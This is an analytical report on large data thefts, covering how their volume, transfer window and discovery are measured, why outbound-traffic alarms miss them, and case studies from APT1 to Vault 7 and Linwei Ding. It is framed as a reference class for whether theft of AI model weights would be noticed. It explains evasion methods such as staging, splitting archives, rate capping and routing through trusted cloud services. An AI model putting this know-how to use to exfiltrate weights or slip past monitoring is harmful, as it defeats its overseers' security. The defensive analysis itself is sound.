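# How much data large thefts took, how long they lasted, and how they were discovered

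## How the size, length and discovery of a data theft are measured

*Appendix A List of Acronyms*, a glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines data exfiltration as "the unauthorized transfer of information from an information system". Intelligence services, criminal gangs and employees have all carried out large thefts of data, and investigators, courts and victims have documented a fair number of them. These cases bear on whether anyone would notice if someone copied a file of a terabyte (a trillion bytes) or more out of a guarded network. This matters particularly to companies that train large AI models, because a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, can fill a file of about that size.

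Past thefts can serve as a reference class, a set of cases used to estimate how a similar future case is likely to go. Comparing them requires care with units and terms, because accounts of a breach often fail to distinguish the time the intruder spent inside the system from the time spent transferring the data out, or a forensic count from the thief's own claim.

### Dwell time, transfer window and rate

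Thieves who break into a network often stage the data first, collecting, compressing and splitting it inside the victim's systems rather than sending out each file as they find it. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Staged* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, gives one reason: gathering the data in one place reduces the number of connections to the thieves' own server, and so the risk of detection. In a cloud account, the thieves may create a new virtual machine and stage the data there. Staging gives the defender a chance to catch the theft before any data leaves, because large archives appear in temporary folders and compression tools run where they normally do not. It also makes the size of a theft harder to measure, because a compressed archive is smaller than the files inside it and a reported volume may refer to either.

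Dwell time is the time from an intruder's first access until discovery. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes the best-known statistic on it, the median number of days an attacker is present before being detected (Reed, 2023). *M-Trends 2026* reports a median of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before (Kutscher, 2026). The median for cyber-espionage was 122 days. These figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found yet.

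The transfer window is the part of the dwell time during which data was leaving, and it can be much shorter than the whole. Suppose an intruder gets in on 1 March, sends out a terabyte between 10 and 12 June, and the victim discovers the breach on 1 September. The dwell time is 184 days and the transfer window is two days. Discovering the breach in July would have shortened the dwell time but would not have reduced the amount of data stolen.

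Volume and transfer window together give the average rate. A byte is eight bits, so

average rate in bits per second = 8 × bytes ÷ seconds

Transferring one terabyte in a day requires an average of about 93 megabits per second (Mbit/s), or 8 × 10¹² bits over 86,400 seconds. Transferring it over thirty days requires about 3 Mbit/s, roughly the load of one video call.

The average rate of a theft can be far below the rate during bursts. A thief who sends a terabyte over thirty days, but only for one hour each night, averages 3 Mbit/s across the month and about 74 Mbit/s while sending. Dividing by the dwell time instead of the transfer time distorts the figure much more. In the example of the intruder who got in on 1 March, it gives 0.5 Mbit/s, while the true average over the two days of transfer was 46 Mbit/s. When investigators know only the dwell time, they can therefore calculate only a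 minimum for the transfer rate.

### What defenders can watch

Flow records are logs of who connected to whom, when, and how many bytes passed. Routers from Cisco, Juniper and other makers generate them and send them to another machine for analysis (*Network Anomaly Detection*, 2010). Because the records leave out the content of the traffic, they take up little space and can be used even when the traffic is encrypted. *Analysis of high volumes of network traffic for Advanced Persistent Threat detection* (Marchetti, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2016) studied a real network of about 10,000 machines that carried about 600 Mbit/s in business hours. The network produced about 140 million flow records a day, which fitted into 1.7 gigabytes (GB).

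A flow record does not show what the bytes were, so a backup to a cloud provider and a theft through the same provider may look alike. Looking for unfamiliar destinations is of limited help. In a single day, the machines on that network contacted about two million outside addresses exactly once each, partly because cloud services use so many addresses. Thieves take advantage of this by sending data through ordinary web and cloud-storage services, which the victim's machines probably use already and the firewall may already allow. MITRE ATT&CK lists this as a separate technique.

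Outbound-volume monitoring counts the bytes that leave a machine or network and raises an alarm when the count is abnormal. *Malicious Overtones* (2019) mentions research systems that also track the number of connections, the number of outside addresses, the ratio of outbound to inbound traffic and unusually long connections. It proposes adding the timing of the traffic, which totals leave out. Thieves can try to evade monitoring by sending less at a time. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Transfer Size Limits* (2017) records groups that cut their archives into pieces of a few megabytes or less, and others that capped the speed of their upload tool. Small pieces defeat an alarm on large single transfers but still add up in a machine's daily total. A speed cap lowers the daily total but makes the transfer take longer.

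Traffic inspection goes further and reads the content, decrypting it where necessary, to find signs of attack or theft. *Machine Learning for Detecting Data Exfiltration* (2020), a review of the research, describes a typical rule that blocks any outgoing traffic containing listed credit card numbers. This works if the defender knows what to look for and can read it, but the review notes that most traffic is encrypted and that theft resembles normal traffic. A company can decrypt its employees' web connections at the network border, but if the thief encrypted the archive during staging, its contents will still be unreadable.

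Thefts can also be detected at the source, where logs of database queries and file access record the reading of the data, whatever route it takes afterwards. However, legitimate jobs also read in bulk. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company's systems and planted 39 thefts that were visible in only one log, including reads of whole database tables and sudden surges in copying between data centres. Every detection system that kept false alarms to a number analysts could handle missed all 39. Canale then added a separate norm for each account, table and hour of the day, and one for the volume of each copying stream, which led to the detection of 29 of the thefts. Norms that ignored the hour set off alarms on nightly backups and missed 12 of the 14 copying surges. The detection rate would probably be lower in practice, because Canale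 designed the norms after seeing that these thefts were missed, and every system in the simulation kept complete logs.

Some routes bypass the victim's internet connection, so a meter there doesn't record them. MITRE's list includes USB drives, phones, and transfers to another account that the thief controls on the same cloud service. Some machines also have no monitoring of their own. Kutscher reports that espionage groups deliberately target routers and remote-access gateways, which typically lack the detection software that companies install on laptops and servers.

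### An alarm threshold, worked through

Whether the theft of a terabyte (TB) stands out depends on where the defender measures traffic. In a site's total outbound traffic, it can be almost impossible to notice. A hypothetical site sends out an average of 40 TB a day, with a standard deviation of 4 TB, and has an alarm set at 52 TB, three standard deviations above the mean. An extra terabyte raises the day's total by a quarter of a standard deviation. If daily totals follow a normal distribution, the chance of an alarm that day rises from about 0.13% to 0.3%.

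If the server that holds the file normally sends 5 GB a day, the same terabyte measured there is 200 times the daily norm. Even spread over thirty days, it adds 33 GB a day, more than six times the server's usual traffic. Official guidance supports both kinds of count. One NIST control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration*, lists comparing traffic with its expected volume and type as a way to prevent exfiltration, and also requires organisations to run exfiltration tests. Another, in the copy kept by SPARTA, a catalogue of security measures for space systems, calls for analysing outbound traffic at the network's edge and at chosen points inside it.

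Counting per machine produces many false alarms when there are many machines. If the invented server has a standard deviation of 1 GB and its alarm is set at 8 GB, again three standard deviations above the mean, chance alone will set it off about once in two years. Across 10,000 such machines, that means 13 or 14 false alarms every day.

Caulfield (2025), in *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game*, turned this trade-off into a small mathematical model. A thief divides an amount of data D into n equal rounds and sends D/n in each. The alarm goes off when normal traffic plus the stolen portion exceeds the threshold on any link along the route. If P is the chance of escaping notice in one round, then the thief's expected haul is

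(D/n) × (P + P² + … + Pⁿ)

because every round succeeds only if all the earlier ones did. Caulfield then let both sides choose their best strategies. As the amount of data grew, the thief stretched the theft from 40–50 rounds to 280–350 and kept the rate roughly constant, since it is the rate that triggers alarms. On links whose traffic varied more from round to round, the thief could go faster and get away with more. Low thresholds stopped almost all theft, at a heavy cost in needless inspections.

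The same reasoning gives a fairly encouraging result for the invented server. A thief who adds only 1 GB a day has a 2.3% chance of setting off the alarm on any given day. On average, the alarm goes off after about six weeks, when the thief has taken about 44 GB. Taking a full terabyte at that rate would require 1,000 days.

Theft is harder to detect on real networks than in Caulfield's model, which assumes that traffic is normally distributed and that the defender stops the theft at the first alarm. An analyst who gets a dozen false alarms a day may well dismiss the true one. Marchetti and colleagues found that traffic on their network followed heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few machines send far more than the rest, and concluded that "no effective threshold can be set on a heavy-tailed distribution". This is a strong objection to using one threshold for all machines, but a weaker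 one to using a separate norm for each machine. Their own method relies partly on such norms. It ranks machines by how far their behaviour has moved from that of their own past two weeks, how much it differs from that of the other machines, and how unusual the direction of the change is.

The researchers tested the method by adding artificial thefts to real traffic. They chose a machine that normally uploaded about 6 megabytes (MB) a day and gave it an extra 40 GB in one trial and 9 GB in another. A plain ranking by bytes sent put the machine third in the first trial and seventh in the second, while their method put it first and second. In a longer, five-month test, the plain ranking never brought a theft of less than 1 GB into the top 50 on a typical day, except on the very busiest machines. The new method helped little on those machines. It typically ranked a 10 GB theft from a machine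 at the 99th percentile of uploads seventh, while the plain ranking put it fifth.

None of these trials came near a terabyte, but the figures allow a rough extrapolation. On the day of the first test, the busiest machine uploaded 47 GB. A terabyte in one day would have been about twenty times that, putting the thief's machine at the top of any list ranked by upload volume. Spread over a month, a terabyte is about 33 GB a day, which would have ranked the machine third. Someone reading the list could notice that if they expected the machine to upload little.

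### Four kinds of volume figure and five questions

Reported volumes come from sources of very different quality, so it helps to label each figure by its origin.

| Kind of figure | Where it comes from | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Measured volume | Logs, forensics or seized equipment | The best available, though gaps in the logs can make it too low |
| Stated volume | A victim, court or official body that does not give the measurement behind it | Depends on what the speaker knew and had reason to say |
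| Published volume | The size of what the thieves released | A lower bound on what they took, if the files are authentic |
| Claimed volume | The thieves alone | Weak evidence, since a bigger number helps them to extort or impress |

Measured figures are scarce, partly because intrusions can last so long. Kutscher describes intruders who stayed for nearly 400 days in organisations that followed the common practice of keeping logs for 90 days. By the time anyone investigates, the records that would have shown how much data was taken, and when, may no longer exist.

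Five questions then make one theft comparable with another:

1. How much data left, and which kind of figure is that?
2. How long was the transfer window?
3. What average rate follows from the two?
4. By what route did the data go?
5. How did the victim find out?

Discovery needs a precise definition. In 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the organisation itself was the first to detect evidence of malicious activity, up from 43% the year before. But that evidence can be a suspicious login or malware on a laptop, and it may turn up long after the files have gone. When the question is whether anyone notices terabytes being stolen, a case counts as noticed only if someone saw the data leaving. It also matters whether they saw it in time to cut off the transfer.

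## Chinese state espionage campaigns, from APT1 to 2026

Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) is one of the few detailed public accounts of a theft of several terabytes. It describes a hacking group, known as APT1 or Comment Crew, that had broken into at least 141 organisations since 2006. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for skilled intruders who pick a target and stay in its network.) The group took 6.5 TB of compressed data from one victim over ten months. Mandiant traced the group to four large networks in Shanghai and concluded that it was probably Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army, China's military.

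In January 2013, before Mandiant published its report, China's Defence Ministry said it was "unprofessional and groundless" to accuse the Chinese military of cyber attacks without conclusive evidence. Mandiant printed the statement at the front of the report. It also conceded that its evidence left one other possibility, that a secret organisation of mainland Chinese speakers was doing the same work right outside the unit's gates, though it thought this unlikely. The figures for volume and duration do not depend on who was responsible.

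### How APT1 took data out

The group usually got in by email. When an employee opened an attachment that looked like a work document, it installed a backdoor, a program that lets an outsider control the machine. The backdoor connected out to a server the group controlled, because firewalls are better at blocking incoming connections than outgoing ones. The intruders then stole passwords and moved through the network using real users' accounts. They installed more backdoors as they went, so that losing one would not end their access.

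APT1's hackers packed the files they wanted into password-protected archives and split large archives into pieces. One script that Mandiant reproduced set the piece size to 200 MB. The hackers sent the data out through a backdoor or by FTP, a standard file-transfer protocol, and then deleted the archives.

Some of the backdoors imitated traffic from the chat services MSN Messenger and Jabber, or from Google Calendar, and many encrypted their connections. The group connected to its victims from Shanghai through "hop points", mostly third parties' computers that it had broken into earlier. A victim's flow records might therefore show only a connection to an American address, and blocking every address in China would have achieved little.

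APT1 had access to victims' networks for an average of 356 days, based on the 91 of 141 victims for which Mandiant could establish the length of access. The longest intrusion lasted at least 1,764 days, or four years and ten months. The group was not active every day, but in the vast majority of cases it kept stealing data for as long as it had access. In one case, an intruder returned once a week for four weeks and used a tool that selects emails by date to take only the past week's messages, which kept each transfer small.

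### The 6.5 TB theft as traffic

Ten months is about 304 days, or 26.3 million seconds, so the average rate of the largest theft was

8 × 6.5 × 10¹² bits ÷ 26.3 million seconds ≈ 2 Mbit/s

This is less bandwidth than one video call uses. On the network of about 10,000 machines that Marchetti and colleagues studied, it would have been about a third of one per cent of traffic during business hours, too little for anyone watching the total to notice.

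The defender has a better chance of noticing the theft when traffic is counted by machine. The theft averaged about 21 GB a day, more than four times what the hypothetical server in the previous section normally sends and well above its alarm threshold of 8 GB. In the trials by Marchetti and colleagues, that much extra traffic would have put a quiet machine between third and seventh in a plain ranking by bytes sent. But this assumes that all the data left from one machine. Mandiant usually found several families of backdoor spread across a network where APT1 had been for more than a few weeks, so the group could have sent the data from many machines. Split evenly across fifty machines, the theft would have added about 0.4 GB a day to each, less than the hypothetical server's ordinary daily variation.

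The average also hides any bursts, and the group probably sent data unevenly because it worked in visits. As a hypothetical example, if it had sent everything in eight hours on one night a week, it would have sent about 150 GB each night at roughly 42 Mbit/s. A defender counting bytes by the hour could have spotted such bursts much more easily than one looking at monthly totals.

Mandiant's account of this theft does not identify the victim or explain how the theft was discovered. Mandiant reports that the network monitoring APT1's victims already had generally "rarely records or identifies the data theft". This is strong evidence because its investigators had looked for such records. It may still somewhat understate how often monitoring detects theft, because an organisation whose monitoring had caught the group in its first week would have had less reason to call in Mandiant.

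### How Mandiant arrived at its figures

Mandiant investigated break-ins at the victims and watched some of the hop points, where it confirmed 1,905 logins by the group between January 2011 and January 2013. It wrote that it had "observed" the theft of 6.5 TB but did not explain there how it counted the bytes, so the figure is best treated as a measurement that outsiders cannot check. The 6.5 TB refers to compressed data, so the files themselves were larger.

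For many victims, Mandiant could not estimate how much data was stolen, because the group deleted its archives and ordinary use of the machines then overwrote the traces. Investigators also often arrived too long after the theft, and some victims put restoring security ahead of finding out what they had lost. One wholesale company lost an unknown number of files over two and a half years, while the intruders repeatedly read the email of its chief executive and its top lawyer. During the same period, news organisations reported that China had negotiated a double-digit cut in the price of one of the company's main commodities, though Mandiant said this might be a coincidence.

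The most quoted number, "hundreds of terabytes", is Mandiant's extrapolation from the number of victims and the size of the largest theft. Mandiant stated it without qualification in its key findings, but wrote in the body of the report that APT1 had "likely" stolen that much. A total of 200 TB across 141 organisations would average 1.4 TB each, about a fifth of the largest theft. If every victim had lost as much as the worst-hit one, the total would be 917 TB. The claim is therefore possible, but it requires the average victim to have lost more than a terabyte, and the largest theft is weak evidence of the average.

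Mandiant called its account a lower bound because it believed it had seen only a small fraction of the group's activity. That is reasonable for the number of victims and the length of access, since the earliest traces of an intrusion tend to disappear, so the first date investigators can find is often later than the actual start. It isn't reasonable for the hundreds of terabytes, because Mandiant inferred that figure rather than counting it.

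### Thefts from the US military and its contractors

The figure of 50 TB often cited in connection with the F-35, an American fighter aircraft, comes from a 2011 presentation by the US National Security Agency (NSA). *Der Spiegel* published three of the slides in January 2015 from the documents leaked by Edward Snowden. An archive of those documents holds the slides under the title *Chinese Exfiltrate Sensitive Military Technology* (NSA, 2015).

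The NSA's estimate of 50 TB covers a whole series of operations, code-named Byzantine Hades, which also took material on the B-2 bomber, the F-22 fighter and nuclear submarines, along with tens of thousands of personnel records. Silicon UK's *Leaked NSA Documents Detail Chinese Theft Of US Fighter Plans* reports more than 500 significant intrusions, which would mean an average of at most about 100 GB each. For the F-35 alone, The Register's *Snowden doc leak 'confirms' China stole F-35 data* (2015) gives only "terabytes", covering radar designs, engine schematics and methods of cooling exhaust gases. Some outlets confused the two amounts, including Defense Mirror, whose *NSA Claims 50 TB F-35 “Secrets” Stolen by Chinese* (2015) attributed all 50 TB to the F-35.

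Both volumes are stated figures, and the larger looks rough, since the NSA also expressed it as "five Libraries of Congress". Silicon UK noted that earlier reports placed the F-35 theft at the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, in 2007. The rate of theft can't be calculated without dates for the transfers, and the slides do not show who discovered the thefts. China denied the claims within days of the leak. Hong Lei, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the evidence "completely unjustified" and said the leaked documents showed that some other countries had "disgraceful records" on cyber security.

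American prosecutors gave an even vaguer figure for APT10, a group they linked to China's Ministry of State Security, the civilian spy agency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong* (2018), an indictment of two alleged members, alleges that the group stole "hundreds of gigabytes" in a campaign that began in about 2006. The data allegedly came from about 90 computers at technology companies and government agencies, including two NASA centres. If the total was below a terabyte, the average was less than about 11 GB per computer. Prosecutors have yet to prove the charges, and the indictment does not explain how the total was calculated.

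APT10's second campaign, from at least 2014, would have been even harder to see in a victim's outbound traffic. The group broke into managed service providers, companies that run other organisations' computers remotely, and used stolen administrator passwords to log in to their clients' machines. It often moved one client's files to the provider's or another client's computers before sending them to its own servers. A client measuring traffic at its own border could have recorded only a normal transfer to its provider, because the files went to APT10 from another network. Prosecutors gave no volume for the campaign. They wrote that the group usually deleted the stolen files from the computers it had used, which prevented anyone from identifying exactly what it took.

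The group also broke into more than 40 computers to steal US Navy data, including the names, Social Security numbers and salaries of more than 100,000 personnel. Even at 10 kilobytes per person, those records total about 1 GB, which many servers send in an ordinary day, so the size of a theft like this is a poor guide to the harm it does.

The indictment does not identify who discovered the intrusions, but it records two occasions on which outsiders exposed the group's tools. In February 2007, InfraGard, a partnership between the FBI and American businesses, published a list of internet domains that APT10 used, and the group abandoned them soon afterwards. In April 2017, a private security company published another list, and APT10 switched to new domains and new variants of its malware.

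American officials told The Washington Post (*China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare*, 2018) that Chinese government hackers had stolen 614 GB from a contractor to the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in early 2018. The stolen data included material on a secret project called Sea Dragon, sensor data and the submarine force's electronic warfare library. All of it was on the contractor's unclassified network. Investigators attributed the theft to a provincial branch of the Ministry of State Security.

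The officials placed the breaches in January and February. If the transfer filled both months, it averaged about 1 Mbit/s, or 10 GB a day. If it took a single day, the rate was 57 Mbit/s. The first rate would be hard to notice in a large company's total traffic, while the second could be obvious at a small one. A figure as specific as 614 GB suggests that someone measured it, but the Navy never confirmed it to The Washington Post, and its spokesman told the paper that it would be inappropriate to discuss details. The German broadcaster DW pointed out that the officials were unnamed. This too is therefore a stated volume. The officials' account does not include how the breach was discovered.

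### Longer stays and quieter routes since 2023

More recent reports from Google and Mandiant describe in detail how intruders avoid detection but contain very little about how much data they took. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Another BRICKSTORM*, described a series of intrusions at American law firms, software companies and other businesses. They named the campaign after its main backdoor and attributed it to UNC5221 and related groups, all of which they suspected of links to China. The intruders remained undetected for 393 days on average.

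The BRICKSTORM mean of 393 days is slightly longer than the 356 days for APT1, although the APT1 figure measures how long the intruders had access and the BRICKSTORM figure measures how long they went undetected. The BRICKSTORM mean is also more than three times the median of 122 days that Kutscher gives for cyber-espionage in 2025, partly because a few very long stays pull a mean upwards. In 393 days, an intruder could send out a terabyte at 0.24 Mbit/s, or about 2.5 GB a day.

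The intruders stayed so long partly because they put the backdoor on poorly monitored appliances, such as remote-access gateways and the servers that manage virtual machines. They could also use the backdoor as a relay to browse a company's internal websites. In multiple cases they logged in to a company's code store with a real account and downloaded whole repositories as ZIP files. They also targeted the mailboxes of developers, administrators and people whose work related to China's economic and espionage interests.

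In at least two cases, the intruders used the management server to copy entire machines that held passwords. They never switched the copies on, so the security software inside them never ran. According to the log of one such operation, the copy was ready at 03:42 and the intruder deleted it at 04:05, which left about 23 minutes to take out the files.

Yoder and colleagues describe what the intruders took but do not give the number of bytes. In many cases, the intruders had stayed longer than the victim kept logs. In several cases, they had also removed the backdoor, and investigators found it only by examining old backups. Multiple customers discovered BRICKSTORM by scanning their backups for its code. These thefts do not count as noticed under the previous section's test, because people found the malware rather than the data leaving.

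Monitoring traffic could have worked here, though. Laptops contact unfamiliar destinations too often for this to be a very useful warning, but an appliance has little reason to contact the internet from the address its administrators use, except to fetch updates and send crash reports to its maker. Yoder and colleagues therefore advise treating any established connection from such an address to anyone other than the manufacturer as very suspicious. Sending the data more slowly does not defeat this check, because it depends on the destination rather than the number of bytes. But it requires a complete list of the appliances, which many organisations lack.

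Another group found a way to steal email without sending it through the backdoor. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) traces an intrusion at a North American medical research university to a group that Google calls UNC6508 and links to China. In September 2023 the group broke into a server running REDCap, a program that medical researchers use to build databases and surveys. Three months later it installed malware that recorded the username and password of everyone who logged in. The malware copied itself into each new version of REDCap, so upgrading the program did not remove it.

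More than a year after the break-in, the group found that some of the stolen passwords also gave access to an administrator's account. It used the account to create a rule in the university's email system, of the kind organisations normally use to check messages for prohibited content. The rule, misspelled "Patroit", searched messages for keywords and addresses connected with military strategy, advanced technology and medical research, and silently sent a copy of each match to a Gmail account. Cloud email systems apply these rules on the provider's own servers, so a meter at the university's network border would not have recorded the copies. The change would have appeared in the administrators' audit log, which Whitsell and colleagues recommend checking.

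Sources disagree on how long the intrusion lasted. UT Austin's *A hidden hand in the research lab* reports more than 14 months of undetected access, but its dates, September 2023 to November 2025, are about 26 months apart. Google's researchers give the same dates for the first break-in and the last activity they observed, and say only that the group went undetected for more than a year. About 26 months is therefore the better figure for access, but the exact time before detection is unknown. The data transfer was much shorter than either period, at least for the email, because the group could not start forwarding it until it had the administrator's account.

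There is no public figure for how much data this theft took. The amount may have been small, since the rule copied only messages that matched its list. Google's researchers discovered the campaign, disabled the Gmail account and notified the university and other organisations in the United States and Canada where they had found the same malware.

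## Leaks by insiders on classified networks and in technology firms

The intruders described so far had to send stolen files across the internet, where a defender could in principle count the bytes. Employees and contractors can also carry files out of the building. Between 2010 and 2023, insiders took a great deal of secret material from American intelligence agencies and the US military. Most of them had permission to use the systems they took it from, so there was no break-in to discover.

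### Discs, memory cards and boxes of paper

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. She copied files from a classified network onto rewritable CDs at her workstation, carried the discs out and later sent the files from her own computer. That transfer did not touch the classified network, so monitoring that network's outbound traffic could not have revealed it.

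Text takes up so little space that a few CDs are enough for a leak of this kind. One CD holds about 700 MB, or 140,000 reports of 5 kilobytes each. The average rate is useful for comparing thefts over a network, but it is of little use here because the thief's limits are the speed of the disc drive and the number of trips past the guards.

The reports crossed the network only between the servers that stored them and Manning's workstation. Analysts download reports as part of their work, so that traffic would have looked fairly ordinary unless someone compared it with her past habits or those of her colleagues. The Army found out because Manning described the leak in online chats to Adrian Lamo, a former hacker, who reported her to the authorities. WikiLeaks had already begun publishing by then.

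Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, has said that he took files out on memory cards small enough to hide easily. The size of his 2013 leak depends on whether one counts the documents he accessed, those he took or those journalists published. Officials estimate that he took far more documents than journalists published. Snowden has dismissed the official number as a crude count of everything he handled on a computer during his career, and Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists who received the files, has also rejected it.

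Outsiders can't easily determine how much Snowden took. An access log shows that an account opened a document, but only a separate log of files copied to the memory card would show whether the user kept a copy. The published documents set a minimum for what he took, and complete access logs would set a maximum. The public learned of the theft from newspaper articles in June 2013, when he was already in Hong Kong.

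Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, took secret material home for years, on paper and on digital devices, until FBI agents searched his house in Maryland in 2016. Prosecutors measured the digital material in terabytes, but they counted everything on the seized devices, so the total is a poor guide to how much was secret. Martin pleaded guilty in 2019 to illegally keeping national defence information, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. Prosecutors did not charge him with passing any of it on.

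### Vault 7 and the CIA's missing logs

The largest data loss in the CIA's history became public on 7 March 2017, when WikiLeaks announced that it had obtained hacking tools from the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence, a collection known as Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), completed that October, concluded that an employee had stolen at least 180 GB and as much as 34 TB in the spring of 2016, but the agency could not narrow the estimate further. A redacted version of the report became public in 2020. Senator Ron Wyden obtained it from the Department of Justice after lawyers had used it as evidence in court, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

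The task force also expressed the loss as 11.6 million to 2.2 billion Microsoft Word pages. Both ends work out at about 15.5 kilobytes a page, so the page counts were almost certainly converted from the byte figures.

The range is so wide because the stolen data came from a development network called DevLAN, which had no user activity monitoring (software that records what each person does on a machine) and no robust audit logs on its servers. Without complete logs from which to add up the copied files, an investigator can usually set only a minimum (what the thief demonstrably had) and a maximum (everything the thief could have reached). In the public version of its report, the task force does not explain how it arrived at either figure, but it describes its view of the size and timing of the loss as "educated assumptions".

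Users of DevLAN also shared administrator passwords, which would have made the theft harder to reconstruct even with better logs, because an entry might not have identified the person behind it. One person could reach more material because old data remained available indefinitely and the agency had not separated most of its sensitive tools from one another.

The material WikiLeaks published does little to narrow the range. The trade publication TechTarget put the leak at nearly 9,000 documents and files. They came from two parts of DevLAN, the source code store Stash and the document-sharing platform Confluence. The task force believed that WikiLeaks had everything from both. It had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold" folder, a third part of DevLAN that held the finished versions of the tools.

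The CIA gave three reasons for this judgement. The agency had protected Gold better, WikiLeaks had published material from Stash although Gold held newer versions that were easier to use, and Gold's size, several terabytes, made it harder to export. The last reason has some force but is not very reassuring. At 100 MB a second, a plausible speed for an external drive, copying 180 GB takes half an hour, 3 TB a little over eight hours, and the full 34 TB almost four days. Someone copying files in an office would find 180 GB much easier to take unnoticed, but could still copy 3 TB overnight.

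If the thief left Gold behind, the upper estimate would fall by only several terabytes. The thief may also have taken more than WikiLeaks received.

The task force did not publicly identify how the data left DevLAN, but it listed the shared passwords and the lack of effective controls on removable media among the network's failings. DevLAN still met all the CIA's security requirements at the time, because the agency did not require its "mission systems", the specialised networks that individual units ran for themselves, to have the safeguards that protected its main office network.

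The CIA did not notice the theft for about a year, until WikiLeaks announced it. If the thief had given the data to a foreign state instead, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It added that the same would be true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems. This is unusually good evidence of poor monitoring, since the task force was writing for the agency's own director and had little reason to exaggerate its failures. The case also suggests that famous leaks are an unrepresentative sample of insider thefts, because publishing the files reveals the theft.

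In 2018, federal authorities identified Joshua Schulte, a former CIA employee, as the suspect. The jury at his first trial could not agree on the most serious charges, as TechRadar reported in *The WikiLeaks breach might just have done the CIA a favor*. A second jury convicted him in 2022 of stealing the files and passing them to WikiLeaks, but the conviction did not establish how much data he had taken. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for these crimes and for possessing child sexual abuse images.

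### Teixeira's photographs and the warnings his unit ignored

A leak can do great harm without involving much data. In 2022 and 2023, Jack Teixeira, a computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret intelligence on Discord, a chat service popular with video gamers. At first he typed out documents, and later he photographed printed pages. The documents included American assessments of the war in Ukraine.

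If a phone photograph takes up 3 MB, 300 of them take up 0.9 GB, and typed text would take up far less. Many people send more than 0.9 GB from their phones in a week. The photographs reached Discord without crossing the military's classified network, so an alarm on that network's outbound traffic could not have caught them at any threshold.

The government discovered the leak after the images had spread from a small chat group to larger websites. Newspapers reported on them in April 2023, and the FBI arrested Teixeira within days. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year sentence.

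His colleagues had a chance to stop him much earlier. The Air Force inspector general found that members of his unit had seen him looking at intelligence that his job did not require. Supervisors told him to stop, but people who knew of the incidents did not report them fully to security officials. Some deliberately withheld information because they feared the officials would overreact. The inspector general also found that the unit had no permanent system for monitoring what people printed. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

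The CIA's task force had described a similar failure six years earlier. It wrote that the agency had missed warning signs about one or more people with access to secrets, or had failed to coordinate its response, partly because its medical, security and counterintelligence offices and its line managers did not share what they knew. The agency's reviews of staff with special computer privileges also focused on the main office network and left out developers on mission systems, who had extraordinary access. In both organisations, therefore, information about the person responsible might have exposed a leak that could not be detected from network traffic.

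Discs, memory cards, printouts and photographs all bypass the network link where a defender counts outgoing bytes, but some leave more traces than others. A computer can record every file copied to a memory card, and administrators can disable the port. A print server can log each job, including the user and the number of pages. When someone photographs a screen, the only record is the log entry from opening the document. To catch that kind of theft, a defender has to notice that the person had no good reason to read the document.

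### Linwei Ding and Google's AI secrets

Linwei Ding's theft from Google crossed the company's network, but Google did not notice it for more than a year and a half. Ding joined in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres, so he had permission to read confidential documents about them. He took files on how to build and run this infrastructure. They described Google's AI chips, the machines built around them and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train large models, but did not include model weights.

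According to the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Ding copied text from internal files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDF files, and uploaded them from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. The uploads began on 21 May 2022 and continued at intervals for 346 days, until 2 May 2023.

Google's data loss prevention system monitored and logged certain transfers into and out of its network, and Google also logged employees' transfers to file-storage services. Prosecutors said that Ding's method helped him evade immediate detection, but they did not explain exactly why it worked. One likely reason is that text pasted into a new PDF no longer has the original file's name, location or confidentiality label, so a system that relies on those would not recognise it. A system that compared the text itself with Google's documents might still have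 caught it. Uploading to Google's own cloud service may also have helped, since Google's employees presumably do so often. *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports that when TechTarget asked how Ding had evaded detection, Google mentioned its "strict safeguards" but did not answer the question.

Prosecutors' figures for the size of the theft grew as the case went on. The first indictment alleged more than 500 files, and the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleged more than 1,000. When the judge was considering whether to overturn part of the verdict, the government's total was 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News. The earlier figures were minimums, so they do not conflict with this total. The Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*,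 mentions only "more than two thousand pages", probably because it leaves out confidential material that did not contain trade secrets.

These figures are not in bytes, but the page count allows a rough estimate. At the CIA's conversion rate of 15.5 kilobytes a page, 14,000 pages come to about 217 MB, or 0.6 MB a day over the transfer window. If the PDFs contained many diagrams and averaged 1 MB a page, the total would be 14 GB, or about 40 MB a day. Even 40 MB is only 4% of 1 GB, and in the tests by Marchetti and colleagues, ranking by bytes alone almost always failed below 1 GB. Counting bytes would have been close to useless against Ding, unless he sent nearly everything in a few large batches.

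Google first caught Ding after he sent more files to a second personal account on about 2 December 2023, while he was in China. One of its investigators questioned him by 8 December. Ding said he wanted the files as evidence of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies. He did not mention his earlier uploads or his connections to two Chinese companies, one of which he had founded.

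Prosecutors did not identify which of Google's controls had detected the December upload. Google compared where employees logged in with where they used their door badges, and an employee who appeared to be in two places at once would set off an alert. Another employee had scanned Ding's badge at his American office on three days that month while Ding was in China. The scans made Ding look present in the door records, but they could also have set off an alert by conflicting with his login location.

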